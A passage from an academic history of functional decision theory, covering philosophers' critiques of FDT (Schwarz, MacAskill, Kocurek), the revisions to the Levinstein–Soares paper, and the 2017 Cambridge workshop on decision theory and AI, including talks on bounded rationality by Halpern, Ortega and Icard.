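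However, it is not always clear which traits depend on the decision function. In another of Egan's examples, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but you are fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Soares and Levinstein treated psychopathy as a matter of what a person would decide in various circumstances. An FDT agent then does not press the button, because pressing it would make her a psychopath. They mentioned in a footnote that one could instead treat psychopathy like the lesion. An FDT agent would then press the button if she thought at the outset that she was very unlikely to be a psychopath.

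### Whether FDT agents do better

Preston Greene, who had spoken at the 2015 conference, defended a similar approach in "Success-First Decision Theories", a chapter in a 2018 book on Newcomb's problem that Ahmed edited. Greene compares decision theorists to pharmacists, who test a drug by finding out what happens to the people who take it. Decision theorists have to use thought experiments, but he argues that they too should test a theory by how well its followers do, and should not try to deduce the right theory from axioms.

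Greene took the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. In one example, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, so players who follow it pick at random and win half the time. In practice, most people say "heads" and win much more often. Schelling held that if success requires some rule, the best rule anyone can find is rational, whatever the reasoning behind it.

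According to Greene, EDT fails this kind of test because of the transparent Newcomb problem. FDT does well in that problem because its agents take only one box even when they can see the million inside. Greene's examples of success-first theories include Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory of 2010, which Soares and Levinstein listed among earlier proposals related to FDT.

Most decision theorists think that rational action depends on the agent's beliefs, so a sensible person with false beliefs may do badly. Greene responds by setting the thought experiment in an imaginary world where the agent's beliefs are accurate. Someone who favours CDT can accept this and still want to test acts instead of theories.

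Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, made a similar objection. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and in December 2018 he took the unusual step of publishing his complaints, in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He pointed out that someone who sees a full transparent box gets $1,000 more by following CDT. FDT does better only if one also counts how an agent's dispositions affect the situations it faces. Schwarz agreed that an engineer might care about this, but added that a wise engineer would build a different kind of agent if someone were out to punish FDT agents.

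Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered the point about punishment. They agreed that a predictor who rewarded agents for always picking the alphabetically first option would be unfair, because it would be rewarding a way of deciding. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do, so anyone can win the million by predictably taking one box.

But Schwarz had an example in which nobody rewards or punishes anyone. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and a better life. Both agents owe their existence to the father's FDT reasoning, so that debt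 doesn't justify the FDT agent's choice.

Schwarz thought that changing what agents want was a simpler way to make them cooperate and resist blackmail. Suppose each prisoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma cares as much about the other's sentence as about his own. With the sentences used earlier, the prisoners serve a total of 2 years if both stay silent, 8 if one confesses and 10 if both do. Staying silent gives a lower total whatever the other prisoner does, so two CDT agents would both stay silent. Similarly, a CDT agent who is proud enough will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz admitted that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thought that such situations practically never arise in the real world. That seems right for humans, but less so for programs whose code other parties can read.

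In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill argued that the claim that FDT does better was too vague. He wrote the critique quickly because Carl Shulman had suggested a low-effort way to understand why academic decision theorists and FDT's supporters disagreed. MacAskill distinguished a standard of success from a method for meeting it. In chess, checkmate is the standard, and rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early are methods for meeting it. He treated CDT and EDT as standards for judging acts, so if FDT is only a method for making decisions, it is not a rival to them.

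Soares and Levinstein had written that FDT tells an agent which acts to perform, not which algorithm to have, so they did mean it as a rival. They therefore cannot defend it simply by citing the average wealth of FDT agents, because a critic can ask whether each act was the best one available.

### Choosing an option known to be worse

FDT sometimes recommends an act that the agent knows will leave it worse off. Schwarz imagined a blackmailer who has discovered a secret that would ruin you and will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. You are sure you will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, you should not pay, because blackmailers are less likely to approach people who refuse. Schwarz thought this was insane, since the blackmailer has already approached you and your choice cannot change that. But he admitted that neither side could prove its answer from premises the other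 accepts.

In MacAskill's example, which has higher stakes, you have to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. Long ago, a predictor simulated you. She put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one, and she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She tells you in a note that she predicted you would take the right box and put the bomb in the left. You are the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict your actions again.

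CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, but FDT recommends taking the bomb, because if your decision function produced "left", it would also have produced "left" in the simulation, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thought that any plausible theory should accept Guaranteed Payoffs, his name for the principle that an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the option with the best outcome. He found FDT's answer much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of EDT or CDT.

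A defender of FDT can compare the two policies as they looked before the prediction. An agent that always takes the right box loses $100 every time, while one that always takes the left box dies once in 10²⁴ cases and does better on average unless its life is worth more than $10²⁶. This is a good reason for an engineer who expects the agent to meet this predictor to build the second kind. It is harder to see why it gives *you* a reason to burn to death. You have read the note, so you know that if you take the left box, you will be the one case in 10²⁴ in which the agent dies.

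### When two things run the same algorithm

A predictor can predict what someone will do without modelling their reasoning. MacAskill imagined that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor knows only where each player comes from. As long as she does better than chance, this can be a Newcomb problem. But she is not running anything like the player's algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thought most ways of predicting people were like this. If so, FDT usually recommends two-boxing, although the appeal of one-boxing was part of the reason for proposing it.

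Demski of MIRI suggested to MacAskill that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill replied that the argument for one-boxing had never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her predictions. Price, however, had argued years before that it did, and his lottery test also favours two-boxing against this sort of predictor.

The revised draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* agrees with Demski about a similar case. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes. But according to the same draft, Death might look up your location in an appointment book. If the book is reliable, its contents depend on your decision function, even though nobody has simulated you.

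Eye colour can be a reliable guide too, so reliability cannot be the whole difference. Presumably, the book would have named another city if you were going to decide differently, while your eyes would still have been blue. This is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, which is the kind of judgement FDT is supposed to explain. According to a footnote in the draft, FDT needs a more general theory of when a prediction depends on an agent's algorithm.

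MacAskill also argued that tiny differences could reverse what people should do under FDT. In one case, a physical process both inclines people to take one box and puts money in their boxes. Under FDT, this is a mere correlation, and they should take both boxes. In a second case, another agent examines the process, works out what each person will do, and fills the boxes herself. Under FDT, they should presumably take one. A long series of cases could lie between these two, with whoever fills the boxes understanding a little more in each. At some point in the series, a very small increase in understanding would change what a person ought to do under FDT.

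This is a serious problem if two algorithms are either the same or different, but less serious if similarity comes in degrees, as Soares and Levinstein wanted. EDT's advice also changes suddenly, when the agent's confidence in the predictor passes 50.05%, but at that point both options are almost equally good. FDT's advice could change in the same harmless way if someone worked out how to measure similarity.

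In MacAskill's view, there is no fact about whether a predictor is running your algorithm, and so no fact about what FDT tells you to do. He gave the example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator would not. It might be computing the negative of each sum, or it might be doing ordinary arithmetic in a country where a minus sign means "positive". Nothing inside the machine settles which description is right.

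He thought the best response would be a theory of when a physical process carries out a computation. But on most existing theories, one process can carry out many computations at once. If part of the American economy happened to match your decision function, then under FDT you would have to imagine a different economy whenever you imagined making a different choice. Many other theories that rely on computation face this problem, but FDT is unusual in making the rational choice depend on which computations a physical process carries out.

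### Supposing the impossible

Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, said in a podcast interview that nobody had written up functional, timeless and updateless decision theory with the precision and rigour of the literature on CDT and EDT. She was unsure whether they were real competitors to those theories or only intriguing ideas that might lead to a competitor. The most obvious gap was the lack of an account of logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted agents to suppose that a mathematical function had a different output, but did not explain how to work out what would follow.

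In his referee report, Schwarz raised the problem that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, which Soares and Fallenstein had encountered in 2015. An FDT agent that reasoned this way would conclude that if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

He also doubted that the agent's probabilities would still be coherent. Probability theory requires an agent to be certain of whatever follows logically from its certainties, so an agent certain of the axioms of arithmetic cannot also give probability 1 to a false sum. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that they could adapt a theorem of Joyce's, which derives CDT's formula from simpler principles about preferences. The theorem requires probabilities to remain coherent when the agent supposes something, so Schwarz did not think it could be adapted.

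Another problem is whether an agent that imagines FDT giving a different answer to one decision problem should assume that FDT's answers to all other problems stay the same. If it should not, FDT could recommend an act in one situation because of the benefits of a different act in another.

Schwarz wondered why the agent had to suppose anything impossible, since it could suppose that it was the kind of agent that takes one box, and such agents could exist. Kocurek later developed a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. A particular function could not have had a different output, but the agent could have used a different function, just as the number of planets could have been seven even though eight could not have been seven. Kocurek argued that FDT still recommends taking one box, smoking, and staying in Damascus if the agent supposes only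 that it uses a different function.

In Kocurek's view, the impossible supposition matters only to an agent that is certain both of which function it uses and that it would have used the same function whatever its output. Few people are certain of both, but a program that can read its own code might be. His solution therefore works better for humans than for the artificial agents for which MIRI wanted a decision theory.

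Kocurek proposed a way to keep those agents' probabilities coherent. When a program supposes a contradiction, it may be using the word "not" in an unusual sense. A theorist describing the program can still use "not" in the ordinary sense, and in the theorist's terms the program's probabilities follow the usual rules. To work out what follows from an impossibility, the program looks for other meanings of its words that would make the supposition true. Kocurek admitted the proposal was incomplete, because it does not say which meanings are reasonable. He supports CDT and granted FDT's verdicts only for the sake of argument, but he thought critics had overstated this problem.

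### One rejection, one publication and the changes between drafts

Schwarz refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a journal, which rejected it. He had recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions, but he understood their decision because the paper still had serious problems after one round of revision. He thought it made a significant point but was not clearly written, did not correctly explain its place in the literature, and lacked coherent arguments for its main claims.

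One of Schwarz's complaints was that the paper confused two questions: what would happen if the agent acted differently, and what would happen if FDT gave different advice. Suppose you can see that a transparent box is empty. If you took only that box, you would get nothing, but if FDT recommended taking only that box, the predictor would probably have put a million dollars in it. Schwarz said that Yudkowsky and Soares often wrote as if the two questions had the same answer, and he advised them to discuss only the second.

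The paper with Levinstein did better. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced that *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected journals in the field, had accepted it. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, appeared in May 2020, with Levinstein now the first author. The 2017 version and the revised draft differ in several places where philosophers had raised objections:

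| Subject | 2017 version | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| How predictors work | Good predictors use the same decision procedure as the agent, or a similar one | A predictor may use any method, if the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm |
| Predictions from eye colour | Not discussed | The agent takes both boxes |
| Whose algorithm matters | FDT itself | The agent's own algorithm, with agents who follow FDT as the main case |
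| CDT in Damascus | The agent has to toss a mental coin | The coin is an extra option, and CDT permits paying to flee even without it |
| Logical counterfactuals | FDT needs a theory of logical impossibility to succeed in general | FDT needs either an account of such reasoning or a new formulation that avoids it |

The tone of the abstract also changed. The 2017 version and the revised draft described the counterexamples to CDT and EDT as "fatal". The published abstract omits that word, along with a closing statement that a full version of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals.

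Some of the changes match criticisms made by Schwarz and MacAskill. Schwarz had objected that FDT has agents consider what FDT recommends in general and not just their own dispositions, and the revised draft starts from the agent's own algorithm. The eye-colour example closely resembles MacAskill's example of the Scots and the English, but MacAskill wrote that he had already read a revised version of the paper, so the example may be older than his critique. The revised draft is anonymous and has no acknowledgements that would show who prompted the changes. The journal's referees could have asked for them, or Levinstein could have thought of the objections himself. The decision rule, the main examples and FDT's answers to them stayed the same.

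## The first workshop, Cambridge, July 2017

The series Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence began with a reception at Trinity College, Cambridge, on the evening of 28 July 2017. Ten people gave talks over the next two and a half days. Yang Liu, Price and Hartmann organised the meeting and closed registration once the venue was full.

The Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy's *Workshop on Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) had announced the plan in March. Decision theorists would apply their expertise to the problem of making the long-term development of AI safe and beneficial. The organisers wanted this first meeting to build a community and to draw up a road map of useful research where the two fields overlap. The programme in DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) has the talks in this order:

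| Speaker | Affiliation | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| David Danks | Carnegie Mellon | What people have to specify for a machine |
| R.A. Briggs | Stanford | Whether Newcomb problems occur in real life |
| Reuben Stern | LMU Munich | Whether causes must precede their effects |
| Ramana Kumar | Data61 and the University of New South Wales | Which decision procedures to install |
| Joseph Halpern | Cornell | Agents with limited time or memory |
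| Pedro Ortega | Google DeepMind | A formula for limited agents |
| Frederick Eberhardt | Caltech | The choice of variables in causal models |
| Jiji Zhang | Lingnan University | A decision-theoretic basis for causal models |
| Ulrike Hahn | Birkbeck, London | Whether decision theory is relevant to AI |
| Thomas Icard | Stanford | Decisions made at random |

Ahmed neither spoke at the workshop nor helped to organise it, and none of the speakers gave MIRI as an affiliation. PhilEvents' *Decision & AI 2017* (2017) lists the same speakers and organisers. Price, Halpern and Stern had spoken at the 2015 conference.

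MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), published four months before the workshop, described FDT as the basic framework for its work on logical counterfactuals, but said that academic outreach events and paper-writing had become less important to MIRI since August 2016. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) mentions several academic events in which its staff took part that year, but not the Cambridge workshop. The list is not exhaustive, and it is unclear whether the organisers invited anyone from MIRI.

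Three of the talks were about causal models. Stern's and Zhang's led to papers that the series later published. Eberhardt argued that some variables that can appear together in a model of probabilities cause trouble in a model of causes. For example, causal models depend on imagining a change to one variable while another is held fixed, but nobody can change a temperature in Celsius without also changing it in Fahrenheit. FDT's graphs need some care here, because they have separate points for the output of the decision function and the act, which differ only when there is a malfunction.

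### Kumar's ties to MIRI

Kumar is a computer scientist who works on proofs that a machine can check. The programme listed him under Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, and the University of New South Wales, but he had worked with MIRI for years. MIRI called him a research associate in December 2015, when it announced a paper he had written with Fallenstein. Soares (2016) wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* that Kumar was in charge of the follow-up project in September 2016. The January 2017 slides for *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) list his Australian affiliations and a MIRI e-mail address. It is not clear whether he was still a research associate in July.

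Their project concerned a problem Fallenstein had described in 2015, in which an agent builds a successor and needs to trust the successor's proofs. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar*, proposed to program a toy version. The project had a recommended grant of $36,750 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. The agent operates in a simulated world of robots and has two parts. A complicated program, which nobody has to trust, suggests an action along with a proof that the action is no worse than some default. A simple program checks the proof and carries out the default if the proof fails.

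One partial solution to the problem of trust uses a numbered series of axiom systems. System 100 can prove that everything system 99 proves is true, system 99 can prove the same about system 98, and so on. Each agent builds a successor with a slightly weaker system than its own, so after a hundred generations an agent can no longer trust a successor this way. Kumar and Fallenstein thought a working agent was possible, but estimated that it would take four person-years on top of more than 25 already spent on the tools.

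They also thought it was too early to prove AI systems safe, because it was still unclear what the systems should do. A proof can show that a program follows a certain decision rule, but not that the rule is a good one. Kumar spoke in Cambridge about how to choose the rule.

### Finding norms and installing procedures

Kumar's talk, "New Work for Decision Theorists", presented joint work with Daniel Kokotajlo, then a graduate student in philosophy. They distinguished two projects. One is to discover the norms of instrumental reasoning, the reasoning by which an agent chooses means to its ends. The other is to work out which decision procedures people should install in AI systems, in institutions and, if possible, in themselves.

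Kumar considered CDT and EDT the most popular accounts of the norms, but "clearly not good answers" to the question of what to install. He hoped to persuade the audience that the installation project exists and is important, and that decision theorists can contribute to it. He suggested that some of them may have been working on it all along. Gauthier, who argued for choosing whole policies, is a plausible example.

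Someone might understandably reject both theories for this purpose. Two copies of a CDT program confess even though both would do better if both stayed silent, and EDT programs attract letters demanding money. Institutions face similar choices. Once a kidnapper has taken a hostage, paying the ransom may be a government's best option, but kidnappers may take fewer hostages if everyone expects the government to refuse.

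Someone can accept CDT as the norm and still refuse to install it. Suppose an engineer who follows CDT is building a program that will play Newcomb's game once. The predictor will read the program's code the day after installation, and is right 99% of the time. The engineer's options are worth:

Install a one-boxer: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Install a two-boxer: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

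The installation comes before the prediction and influences it, so CDT itself tells the engineer to install the one-boxer.

The answer changes if the predictor made the forecast years ago by studying the engineer's character. Then nothing the engineer installs can affect the contents of the box, and CDT recommends installing the two-boxer, which will collect an extra $1,000 either way. An engineer who follows EDT and regards the installation as evidence of what the predictor foresaw will install the one-boxer. So the dispute over norms can reappear when an engineer chooses what to install, because the engineer needs some standard for comparing procedures, and CDT and EDT are two candidates.

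### Whether MIRI confused the two questions

Some time after MacAskill published his critique of FDT, a similar distinction came up in a long online discussion between Rob Bensinger of MIRI and a participant who was fairly sympathetic to CDT. They were not discussing Kumar's talk. A MIRI researcher had started the exchange by guessing that academics were unenthusiastic about MIRI's work because they cared less than he did about which decision theory would have good results if he created an agent that used it.

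The participant who was sympathetic to CDT agreed, and thought the two sides were using "CDT" to mean different things. In terms of MacAskill's distinction, philosophers usually mean a criterion for judging acts, while AI safety researchers usually mean a procedure for choosing them. A person can believe in the criterion without wanting anyone to follow the procedure. The participant did not want AI developers to build systems that always act as CDT recommends, and did not think the other CDT supporters he knew wanted this either.

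Moral philosophers make a similar distinction about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Working out the consequences of every act takes time, and people often dislike those who try, so a utilitarian may tell people to follow ordinary moral rules instead. Philosophers call a theory "self-effacing" if it advises people not to use it. Most think this is at best a weak reason to reject a moral theory, and Bensinger's opponent did not see why it should be a strong reason to reject CDT.

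He also thought MIRI had invited the confusion. Yudkowsky and Soares had presented FDT as a contribution to the study of normative principles, so philosophers naturally criticised it as an account of what makes an act rational. Bensinger conceded that the paper explained its place in the philosophical literature poorly. He thought it belonged with the "success-first" theories that Greene had described.

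But Bensinger denied that there were two separate questions. In his view, what makes a decision good is the same in a brain and in a computer, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator, even though they reach the answer by different steps. If scientists could copy human brains into software, defenders of CDT might have to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against their own copies, and if they followed their theory, they would betray those copies.

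Bensinger also argued that CDT's advice about its own replacement is ugly. Suppose a group of like-minded people would benefit if they all voted the same way, and one member followed CDT until her twentieth birthday, then switched to the procedure CDT recommended. He said she would cooperate with people she came to resemble in the summer after her birthday but not with those she had grown up with, and that nothing could justify treating the birthday as so important. His opponent replied that she would have no reason to cooperate with either group, because changing her own procedure does not cause them to vote differently.

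The reply seems right about this case. The engineer's predictor reads the program and responds to what it finds, but the friends in Bensinger's example don't respond to anything. If the friends could tell which procedure she was using and voted accordingly, his objection would apply again.

Bensinger's opponent concluded that AI developers may not need to know whether UDT or CDT is the correct criterion, because someone who accepts either would build a machine that takes one box, even when the boxes are transparent. Later in the discussion he became less sure how far this agreement extends. It fails in the case where the predictor studied the engineer's character.

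Neither theory passed every test that they both thought relevant. UDT sometimes recommends an act that will definitely make things worse, such as taking the box with the bomb in MacAskill's example. CDT sometimes recommends that people stop following it. Another participant asked why there had to be a single correct criterion. He compared the situation to Arrow's theorem, which states that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Perhaps no criterion for decisions satisfies all our intuitions either. Bensinger's opponent thought it quite possible that no criterion is correct, in which case MIRI would have even less reason to read the academic literature.

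### Why MIRI studied decision theory

Bensinger also said that Kumar's kind of question was not MIRI's main concern. MIRI studied decision theory mainly because CDT and EDT both give strange and inconsistent advice, which he took as a sign of large gaps in the current understanding of how decision-making works. The main reason had never been a fear that developers would build CDT into AI systems or forget to make the systems decision-theoretic enough. An AI system that reasoned correctly without anyone having installed a decision theory in it would be fine, he said, provided that it was safe and reliable.

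He used an analogy to explain why the gaps were worth filling. Humans evolved the ability to reason about probabilities without anyone understanding probability theory. Engineers might also use trial and error to build a machine that handles probabilities, but they would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which designs would work or to find the causes of faults. Bensinger thought the same was true of reasoning about what would happen if one acted differently. He also passed on Soares's comparison with rocketry, where knowing the law of gravity does not tell anyone how to build a rocket but makes the job much easier.

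Soares had already given this explanation in 2016, so Bensinger did not invent it to answer critics of FDT. Soares wrote that there were "basic gaps in our models" of good reasoning, especially reasoning about long computations and about the reasoner's own source code. He said that MIRI mostly chose its research by imagining trying to design a safe system with a computer the size of Jupiter and looking for the problems that would remain, rather than by imagining a disaster and working backwards.

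But "never" is too strong. *Desiderata for decision theory*, a draft by tsvibt on an online research forum, lists directing autonomous agents so that they reliably achieve particular goals as one purpose of decision theory. Wei Dai later remembered that Yudkowsky and people around him had a more urgent worry about what procedure an AI would end up using. They thought that unless someone solved decision theory before anyone built superhuman AI, the AI might give in to threats or fail to cooperate with other AIs, with possibly catastrophic results.

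The two explanations are compatible, since installing a good procedure requires understanding what a good procedure is, but they set different standards of success. Kumar's project fails if nobody uses its procedures, whereas Bensinger's could succeed even if no AI system contained code based on FDT, as long as AI designers understood their systems better. This makes Bensinger's version harder to criticise and to assess.

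### Are real Newcomb problems rare?

All of this matters less if CDT and EDT hardly ever disagree. R.A. Briggs, a philosopher at Stanford, argued in "Real-Life Newcomb Problems?" that realistic cases where they disagree are rare. Briggs also mentioned recent rivals to the two theories, meant for more complicated puzzles, and although Briggs named none, FDT would fit the description.

Briggs thought that one could often deal with the realistic cases by changing some other part of the problem's description, without choosing between the theories. For example, suppose that 80% of people who take an aspirin in the morning have a headache at noon, compared with only 10% of people who do not take one. From these figures alone, an EDT agent would regard taking an aspirin as bad news. But the description leaves out that people take aspirin because their heads already hurt. Suppose that among people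 with a headache in the morning, 80% of those who take an aspirin still have it at noon, compared with 95% of those who do not. Once the description includes the morning headache, both EDT and CDT recommend the aspirin.

The tickle defence treats the smoker's craving in the same way. Schwarz's suggestion about the Prisoner's Dilemma instead changes the description of what the prisoners want.

Soares had claimed the opposite in 2014, but his everyday examples, such as the job interview, differ greatly from Newcomb's ideal case. Briggs seems to have the stronger argument about people.

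Problems that are rare for humans could be common for software that other parties can copy or read, and a few of them could be very harmful. So Kumar can accept Briggs's claim about human life and still think it would be bad to install CDT or EDT in such software.

### Hahn and Danks on the relevance of decision theory

Hahn, a psychologist, asked "Is Decision Theory Relevant to the Future of AI?" She examined several arguments that it might have little relevance, some from research on how people judge and decide, and others from the history of computer modelling in cognitive science and AI.

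Both fields give reasons for doubt. People drive, bargain and recognise faces without working out expected utilities, and a program that has learned from examples can do many things without an explicit list of acts, states and probabilities. One reviewer who assessed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy made a related objection. The reviewer expected advanced AI systems to rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, and to use logic only when it helped, so problems about proof might never affect them. Soares answered that a heuristic probably will not work well if the method it approximates does not work.

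Similar doubts came up in another online discussion of MIRI's research. A machine learning researcher said that UDT was of little help in understanding AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or OpenAI Five, which plays a video game. He expected the same of the first powerful AI systems. Someone objected that older theories, including probability theory, game theory and CDT, had a lot to do with how people learned to build such programs. The researcher replied that newer theories might eventually be just as useful, but that if powerful AI was coming soon, he would be surprised if they arrived in time to influence it.

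This argument about timing applies mostly to the disputed parts of decision theory. CDT and EDT share the idea that an agent should weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and an engineer may find that idea useful without having an opinion about Newcomb's problem.

Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, spoke about a difficulty that decision theory and AI share. In both, someone outside the system has to specify what the agent values, which actions are open to it, and in what contexts it is appropriate to use. People give a chess program the goal of winning and the legal moves, and they have to judge when playing to win is inappropriate, such as against a child who needs encouragement. A more autonomous system should need less of this help, but leaving these matters to the system is risky because whether it benefits people depends on getting all three right. Danks considered ways to reduce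 how much people have to specify and how each would affect users.

In terms of Newcomb's problem, Danks was concerned with how the agent comes to want money, to know that there are two boxes, and to realise that it is playing a game. CDT, EDT and FDT all take this as given.

### Halpern's charge for thinking

Halpern, Ortega and Icard spoke about agents with limited time to think. Any procedure running on a real machine is subject to this limit, whether or not the machine ever encounters a predictor.

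Ordinary decision theory has trouble even with a simple bet. A program wins $10 if it correctly states whether the trillionth binary digit of pi is 0 or 1, loses $10 if it is wrong, and gets $1 if it declines to answer. An ideal agent takes the bet because it already knows the digit, which follows from the definition of pi, but a real program has to calculate it.

Halpern described joint work with Rafael Pass and Lior Seeman that deals with this by changing what the agent chooses between. It chooses between programs (strictly, Turing machines, a mathematical model of programs), and pays for the complexity of the one it picks, for example for its running time. If the calculation costs c dollars, the options are worth:

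Calculate the digit: 10 − c

Guess: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

Decline: 1

The agent should calculate if doing so costs less than $9, and otherwise it should decline the bet. So it can be rational for an agent to turn down a bet it could certainly have won.

The same approach can explain some apparent biases. People tend to give too much weight to the evidence they hear first, and two people with different opinions can disagree more after hearing the same evidence. Halpern and his colleagues found that both could result from rational decisions by people for whom thinking takes effort.

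For example, suppose two people, Anna and Ben, have to judge whether a product is safe. A correct judgement is worth $10. They can read reports, each of which is right 80% of the time, but reading one costs 50 cents' worth of effort. At these prices, the best policy is to stop when one is at least 94% confident either way, because it would then take three contrary reports in a row to change one's mind. Anna starts out 80% confident that the product is safe, and Ben starts at 20%. The reports say "safe", "unsafe" and "unsafe", in that order:

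| | Start | After "safe" | After "unsafe" | After "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 94%, stops reading | – | – |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 20% | 6%, stops reading |

They end up almost certain of opposite conclusions, although neither has made a mistake. If Anna had read all three reports, she would have been at 50%. The order matters too, because if the two "unsafe" reports had come first, she would have gone on reading and finished at 50%.

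This shows that such behaviour can be rational, but a critic could say that the explanation is too easy. Many kinds of laziness look sensible if one assumes that thinking takes enough effort, so the explanation needs independent evidence of how much effort it takes.

Halpern also described another approach, in which the agent can think without penalty but has a limited number of internal states and so a limited memory. It cannot keep a full record of what it has seen, so it has to keep a summary, perhaps as a position on a short scale from "probably safe" to "probably unsafe". For a problem that covers several situations of interest, Halpern and his colleagues had a simple algorithm that provably becomes optimal as the number of states grows. It also seemed to reproduce some of the behaviour that people show in experiments.

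Finding the best program for an agent's limits may take more thought than the original problem. This old difficulty is serious for an agent that has to find the program in the moment, but less so for an engineer who can do the thinking in advance. Halpern's theory therefore suits Kumar's installation project better than it suits advice to a person in a hurry.

### Ortega's free-energy rule

Ortega's account does not say which program the agent runs. It charges the agent for moving away from what it would have done without thinking. The quantity that the agent maximises is called the free energy, a name borrowed from physics, and in its standard form it is:

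F(p) = Σₓ p(x) × U(x) − (1/β) × Σₓ p(x) × ln(p(x) / p₀(x))

Here p₀(x) is the probability that the agent would choose option x by default, p(x) is the probability that it chooses x after thinking, and U(x) is the utility of x. The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its default. The number β is high when thinking is cheap and low when it is expensive. The probabilities that maximise F are:

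p(x) = p₀(x) × exp(β × U(x)) / Σᵧ p₀(y) × exp(β × U(y))

Suppose again that red wine is worth $10 to you and white is worth $8, that you would choose either with probability 0.5 if you didn't think, and that β is 0.5. The formula gives red a probability of 0.73. Compare this with two simpler rules:

| Rule | Chance of red | Expected utility | Cost of thinking | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
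| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 |
| Ortega's rule | 0.73 | 9.46 | 0.22 | 9.24 |
| Always choose red | 1.00 | 10.00 | 1.39 | 8.61 |

At this value of β, making sure of the better wine takes more effort than it is worth. If β is 5, thinking takes a tenth of the effort and the probability of choosing red rises above 0.9999. If β is 0, the agent follows its default.

An agent can follow the rule without evaluating the formula. It picks an option at random according to its default, then accepts it with a probability that depends on how good the option is. If it rejects the option, it picks again. In the example, it always accepts red and accepts white with probability exp(−1), or about 0.37. It ends up with red 73% of the time and needs about 1.5 tries on average. Ortega based the theory on this general kind of random computation, in settings with far more than two options.

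Very different agents can therefore behave identically. Someone who orders red wine 73% of the time may have no habit and a $2 preference for red, as in the example. Or he may not care which wine he drinks, and have a habit of ordering red 73% of the time. Nobody could tell the two apart from these orders alone. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a machine will learn what people want by watching what they choose.

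The theory also covers several standard ways of planning ahead. Take a gamble that pays $10 or $8 with equal probability, and give it this value:

V = (1/β) × ln(0.5 × exp(10β) + 0.5 × exp(8β))

As β approaches 0, V approaches $9, the average. As β becomes a very large negative number, V approaches $8, the worst outcome. A backgammon program that averages over dice rolls and picks its own best move uses expectimax. A chess program that assumes its opponent will make the most damaging reply uses minimax. Intermediate values of β can represent an agent that partly trusts its environment, or one that is moderately averse to risk.

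It is less clear that this is the right way to account for the effort of thinking. If you already know that red is worth $10 and white $8, choosing red takes no effort, but the formula still subtracts $1.39. An agent might also think for an hour and decide that its default was right, and the formula would subtract nothing. Halpern's penalty for running time is closer to what people usually mean by the cost of thinking, but it is harder to calculate with.

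### Icard on choosing at random

Ortega's agent often chooses at random, which is odd by the standards of ordinary decision theory. If red wine is worth $10 and white $8, letting a coin toss decide between them is worth $9. Choosing at random is never worth more than choosing the best option, so an ideal agent has no reason to do it. But designers of AI systems use randomness at almost every level. Icard, a philosopher at Stanford, wanted to explain this discrepancy and asked whether one or a few general principles could cover all the uses.

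The cases that had come up around the 2015 conference suggest several reasons to choose at random. Ahmed's traveller in Damascus tosses a coin to be unpredictable, and Slepnev's absent-minded driver tosses one to make up for his poor memory. Ortega's agent chooses at random because making sure of the best option would take too many resources.

Statistical sampling is a different case. To estimate the average of a million numbers, a program can pick a thousand at random and average those. This is much quicker than adding up the whole list and usually accurate enough. Using a fixed selection of a thousand would be just as quick, but the estimate could be badly wrong if the list had a pattern the program did not know about.

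In each of these examples, the agent lacks something an ideal agent is supposed to have, such as privacy, a memory of where it is, or enough time, and randomness partly makes up for it. That may be the kind of general principle Icard had in mind, though it does not determine how much randomness an agent should use. The traveller differs from the others because more memory and faster thinking would not help him as long as Death could still predict his decision.

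## The Munich and Canberra workshops, 2018 and 2019

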